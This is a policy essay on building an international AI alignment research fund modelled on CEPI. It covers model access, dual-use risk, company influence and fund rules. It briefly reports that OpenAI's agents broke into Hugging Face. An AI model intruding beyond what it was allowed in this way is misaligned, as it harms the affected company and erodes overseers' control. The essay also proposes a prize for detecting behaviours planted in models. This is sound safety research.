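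Vaccine funders don't always have decisive evidence either. American regulators approved the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq from antibody data, and CEPI chose its early platforms by expert judgement. This is a good argument for small, exploratory AI safety grants but a weaker one for large grants, because scientists had decades of experience with how antibodies relate to protection, while nobody knows how well a safety test on today's models predicts the behaviour of more capable ones. An alignment fund could require each applicant to say in advance what result would count as failure, and it could spend part of its money on better tests. Until better tests exist, a review like CEPI's stage gates would mostly depend on expert judgement.

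### Who gets to study the models

Frontier developers don't need grants, so a fund has little to offer them in return for model access, meaning permission to study a model more closely than the public can. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the rules on access as fragmented, with the companies deciding case by case.

Britain's Institute has probably had better access to AI models than any pooled fund could expect, yet it lost some of that access in September 2026. In April, according to CEPA, an American think tank, it was the only body outside the United States that could assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the Institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee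 chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, the American government asked both companies to withhold new models from the Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit reported that this reversed the American policy. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that neither company had yet commented. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

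The episode lasted only weeks, and by December the Institute had published results on GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the episode shows that access depends on both the developer and its government. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A pooled fund would have even less authority than the Institute.

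Plenty of research doesn't need privileged access, though. Ho and colleagues argued that researchers can develop many tests through the interface that ordinary customers use. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but older models may be good enough for this. Some companies, including Meta and Mistral AI, publish their weights. Harris and Deb (2024) objected to this in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* because criminals can use those models too. But published weights are also useful to an alignment fund, because no company or government can withdraw them from researchers.

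The drawback is that new behaviour may appear first in the newest systems. The Institute said that the two Astra models had carried out original security research without human help, which it had not seen models do before. Researchers who worked only on older models could not have studied this.

Outside researchers can get much closer access when AI companies are under political pressure. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that evaluate or study AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord on AI, in which it had promised independent assessments, and it was under pressure after its agents broke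 into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Public alarm and a political commitment therefore seem to have secured access that a research grant probably could not have.

Deeper access to AI models also conflicts with broad membership. Ho and colleagues warned that outsiders could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it, and suggested restricting who could join and what each researcher could see. CEPI gains money and legitimacy from each new member, but an AI fund with deeper access might lose a developer's cooperation by admitting a member that the developer or its government distrusts.

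### Whether five-year plans are too slow

CEPI is raising money in 2026 for work that will continue until 2031. Vaccine developers need that kind of commitment because a project can take a decade. An AI safety plan of that length could be out of date halfway through. A plan adopted in 2021 would have come two years before Britain set up its AI Security Institute. In December 2026 the Institute called progress in AI's cyber abilities since April "striking" and said it saw no evidence of a slowdown.

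CEPI's plans determine the length of its fundraising cycles but not how quickly it awards grants, as its first COVID-19 grants showed. An AI fund could similarly raise money for five years at a time and still choose its research topics every year.

A laboratory would probably start more slowly than a fund. Chatham House points out that computing centres consist of many identical units, so builders can expand them faster than a particle accelerator, but the work would still require time, investment and scarce chips. A treaty among governments would take even longer.

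Foundations could start before governments are ready. Harris and Deb argued this for a body that would coordinate AI rules, saying philanthropy has "risk capital" it can commit quickly. They estimated that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed more than half as much to a single alignment organisation, so the first $100 million is now easier to find. Foundations also helped start CEPI, but it grew because governments followed, which might not happen for AI.

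### Research that helps the wrong project

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on alternatives to publishing powerful models, warns that international safety research could spread technology with dangerous as well as beneficial uses, and that leading developers might do less safety research of their own.

A safety result can speed up AI development in two ways. It can help engineers understand models well enough to build stronger ones, and it can make a model reliable enough to sell for riskier jobs. If a method halves the chance of a serious accident in each new use of a model, but the company then puts the model to twice as many new uses, the expected number of accidents stays the same. CEPI hardly has this problem, because a better Lassa vaccine doesn't create more Lassa virus.

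Nobody knows how much funding alignment research would speed up AI development, and the effect surely varies by topic. A public fund could leave commercially useful work to the companies and concentrate on detecting deception, checking developers' claims and studying failures that don't yet affect customers, which should speed up development less.

The fund would still need to review results before publication, because nobody can take back a method once others have copied it. A small group could delay the few results that mainly help someone build or misuse a more capable model, and allow the rest to be published by default.

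The risk that companies would cut their own safety research is harder to manage. If a pool spends $100 million and developers respond by cutting $30 million, total research spending rises by only $70 million. Donors couldn't tell how much companies had cut unless companies published their safety spending, and even then a company could hide a cut by relabeling ordinary engineering as safety work.

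### Company money and company influence

The Venice recommendations named corporations among those who should support the funds. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' summary, mentions only "a wide range of governments and philanthropists", and gives independence and credibility as the reasons for wanting varied funders. The difference may be accidental, but whether to accept company money is one of the main choices in designing such a fund.

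Developers would be paying for research that might embarrass them or delay their products. Chatham House worries that large technology companies could capture even an intergovernmental laboratory, because they have more money, expertise and information. It sees some protection in a council like CERN's, where companies have no vote and each member state has one vote and two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists.

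An AI safety fund can accept money from AI developers without letting them help choose projects or stop researchers from publishing. Company influence is much more dangerous when developers have either power. Refusing the money would not remove that influence, because developers would still choose which models outsiders could see. Taking it may also help get the research adopted.

### Rival governments and reluctant developers

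President Trump called the idea of worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September 2026, Business Standard reported. British officials feared that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Chinese scientists endorsed the Venice recommendations but could not commit their government to them.

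A fund needs much less agreement than a regulator, because its members only have to pay and publish, not show each other their models. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Those countries could afford a pool as large as CEPI's without the United States or China, as Germany, Britain, Norway and Japan have more or less shown through their contributions to CEPI.

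Rivals have more reason to cooperate on verification research than on most other research, because each wants to check what the other is doing. Gardels compares the Venice meeting to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Those conferences influenced several arms control treaties. But Ho and colleagues caution that governments often fail to agree on inspections, as they did for biological weapons. Research could make checks less intrusive and so easier to accept, but governments would still have to want an agreement.

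A vaccine fund relies on others to deliver what it develops, and an alignment fund would rely on them even more. Chatham House notes a delay between a company's discovery of a safety problem and any wider action on it. A developer might adopt a cheap method voluntarily, but if a method delayed a product launch by three months, most developers would want to know that their rivals had to use it too.

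The scientists in Venice proposed that governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case for the most capable models before further training or release. They also suggested that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. A fund can't do either, but it can make such rules more practical by paying for research into faster safety methods. If research cut the delay caused by a method from three months to three days, regulators would find it easier to require the method and developers would have less reason to resist.

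### Grants, laboratories, institutes and prizes

A grant-making fund does better on some of these points than the alternatives and worse on others.

| | Grant-making fund | Shared laboratory | National institutes | Pull funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging success | Experts compare proposals and results | The laboratory's leaders choose priorities | Each institute designs its own tests | Needs an agreed test before work starts |
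| Model access | Varies by grantee | One agreement could cover all staff | The best so far, but developers and governments can withdraw it | Organisers must supply the models |
| Speed | Months for each round | Years to build | Already working | Slow to design, then open to anyone |
| Company influence | Through donations and any role in selection | Through control of information and models | Through the choice of models to share | Small once the rules are public |
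| Adoption | Voluntary | Voluntary, helped by shared staff | Easier where the government can also make rules | Voluntary unless a regulator is the buyer |
| Cost | CEPI raises about $425 million a year | $1–10 billion a year by Curl's estimate | £100 million until 2030 in Britain; $10 million in the US in 2024 | Mostly paid on success |

Pull funding looks least suitable for alignment as a whole, because nobody can yet write the condition for payment. It could work for narrower problems. Suppose an organiser trains 20 models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to hide a dangerous habit in it, and promises $10 million to the first team that correctly labels at least 18. A team that guessed would win about once in 5,000 attempts, so a win would be convincing evidence of skill. But planted habits may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the prize could reward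 a skill that doesn't help find accidental ones. Small teams would also need grants to enter.

National institutes and a grant-making fund could divide the work. The institutes are best placed to negotiate access and run tests that need secrecy, while the fund can support many approaches in many countries. A shared laboratory makes sense only if researchers eventually need experiments too large for either, so governments could wait before building one. A fund that grew out of the institutes' network would also give the network the common budget it lacks.

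### Rules a pooled fund would need

Governments could reduce free-riding by making their pledges conditional. In a matching scheme, the other members would together match each dollar a country contributes. A matching formula written into the agreement is more credible than a threat to close the fund if one member leaves. Matching works only if someone is willing to provide the matching money, which is a good use of philanthropic funds.

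Curl favours compulsory dues. He argues that an international AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution, because some of its decisions will inevitably upset members. CEPI could not do this because it depends on voluntary pledges. But a body that only gives out research grants offends governments less often than a regulator does, and compulsory dues would probably require a treaty. A simpler safeguard is to limit continuing commitments. If a fund receives $100 million a year and its largest donor provides $30 million, it can keep its continuing grants below $70 million a year, so that no project has to stop if that donor leaves.

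The fund should also hold an emergency reserve. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. A crisis would probably bring new money too, but a fund needs some of its own to spend first, as CEPI did in the 2026 Ebola epidemic. Gavi now lists emergency "surge financing" as one of its functions. With a reserve of 10% of a $100 million budget, an AI fund could quickly make about 16 grants of the Alignment Project's average size to study what had gone wrong.

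Staff need to know beforehand what would release the reserve. A reported security incident above an agreed severity could be the trigger, since the American government's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The reserve would protect other projects' budgets, but an emergency might still distract their researchers, as COVID-19 did at CEPI.

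Model access is harder to write into the rules. Grants won't buy it, but the fund could require it of any developer that wants a seat on an advisory body. The agreement would state which models researchers could study, how closely and for how long, and would let them publish after a security check. But a developer could refuse to join, and one that signed might still have to obey its own government. The September dispute is a reason to support some researchers inside the United States, where Anthropic had let similar bodies test Mythos 5.1, so that one political decision could not stop all the work. Britain could also raise access during its 2027 presidency of the G20, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a global agreement on AI.

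If governments obtain the access, the fund could pay the evaluators who use it. Evaluators paid by the developer have a reason to avoid harsh conclusions, and grants from a pooled fund would weaken that reason.

Company influence is easier to limit by rule. Curl recommends proposals by the law professor Kristina Daugirdas for donations with conditions attached: a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on any one donor's share of a programme, and a list of acceptable restrictions drawn up in advance. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. A 10% cap would have limited it to about £2.4 million and cost the project £3.2 million, or roughly seven average grants, which is a modest price for independence. The fund would also need to limit the industry's combined share, because several developers with similar interests could together supply most of the money.
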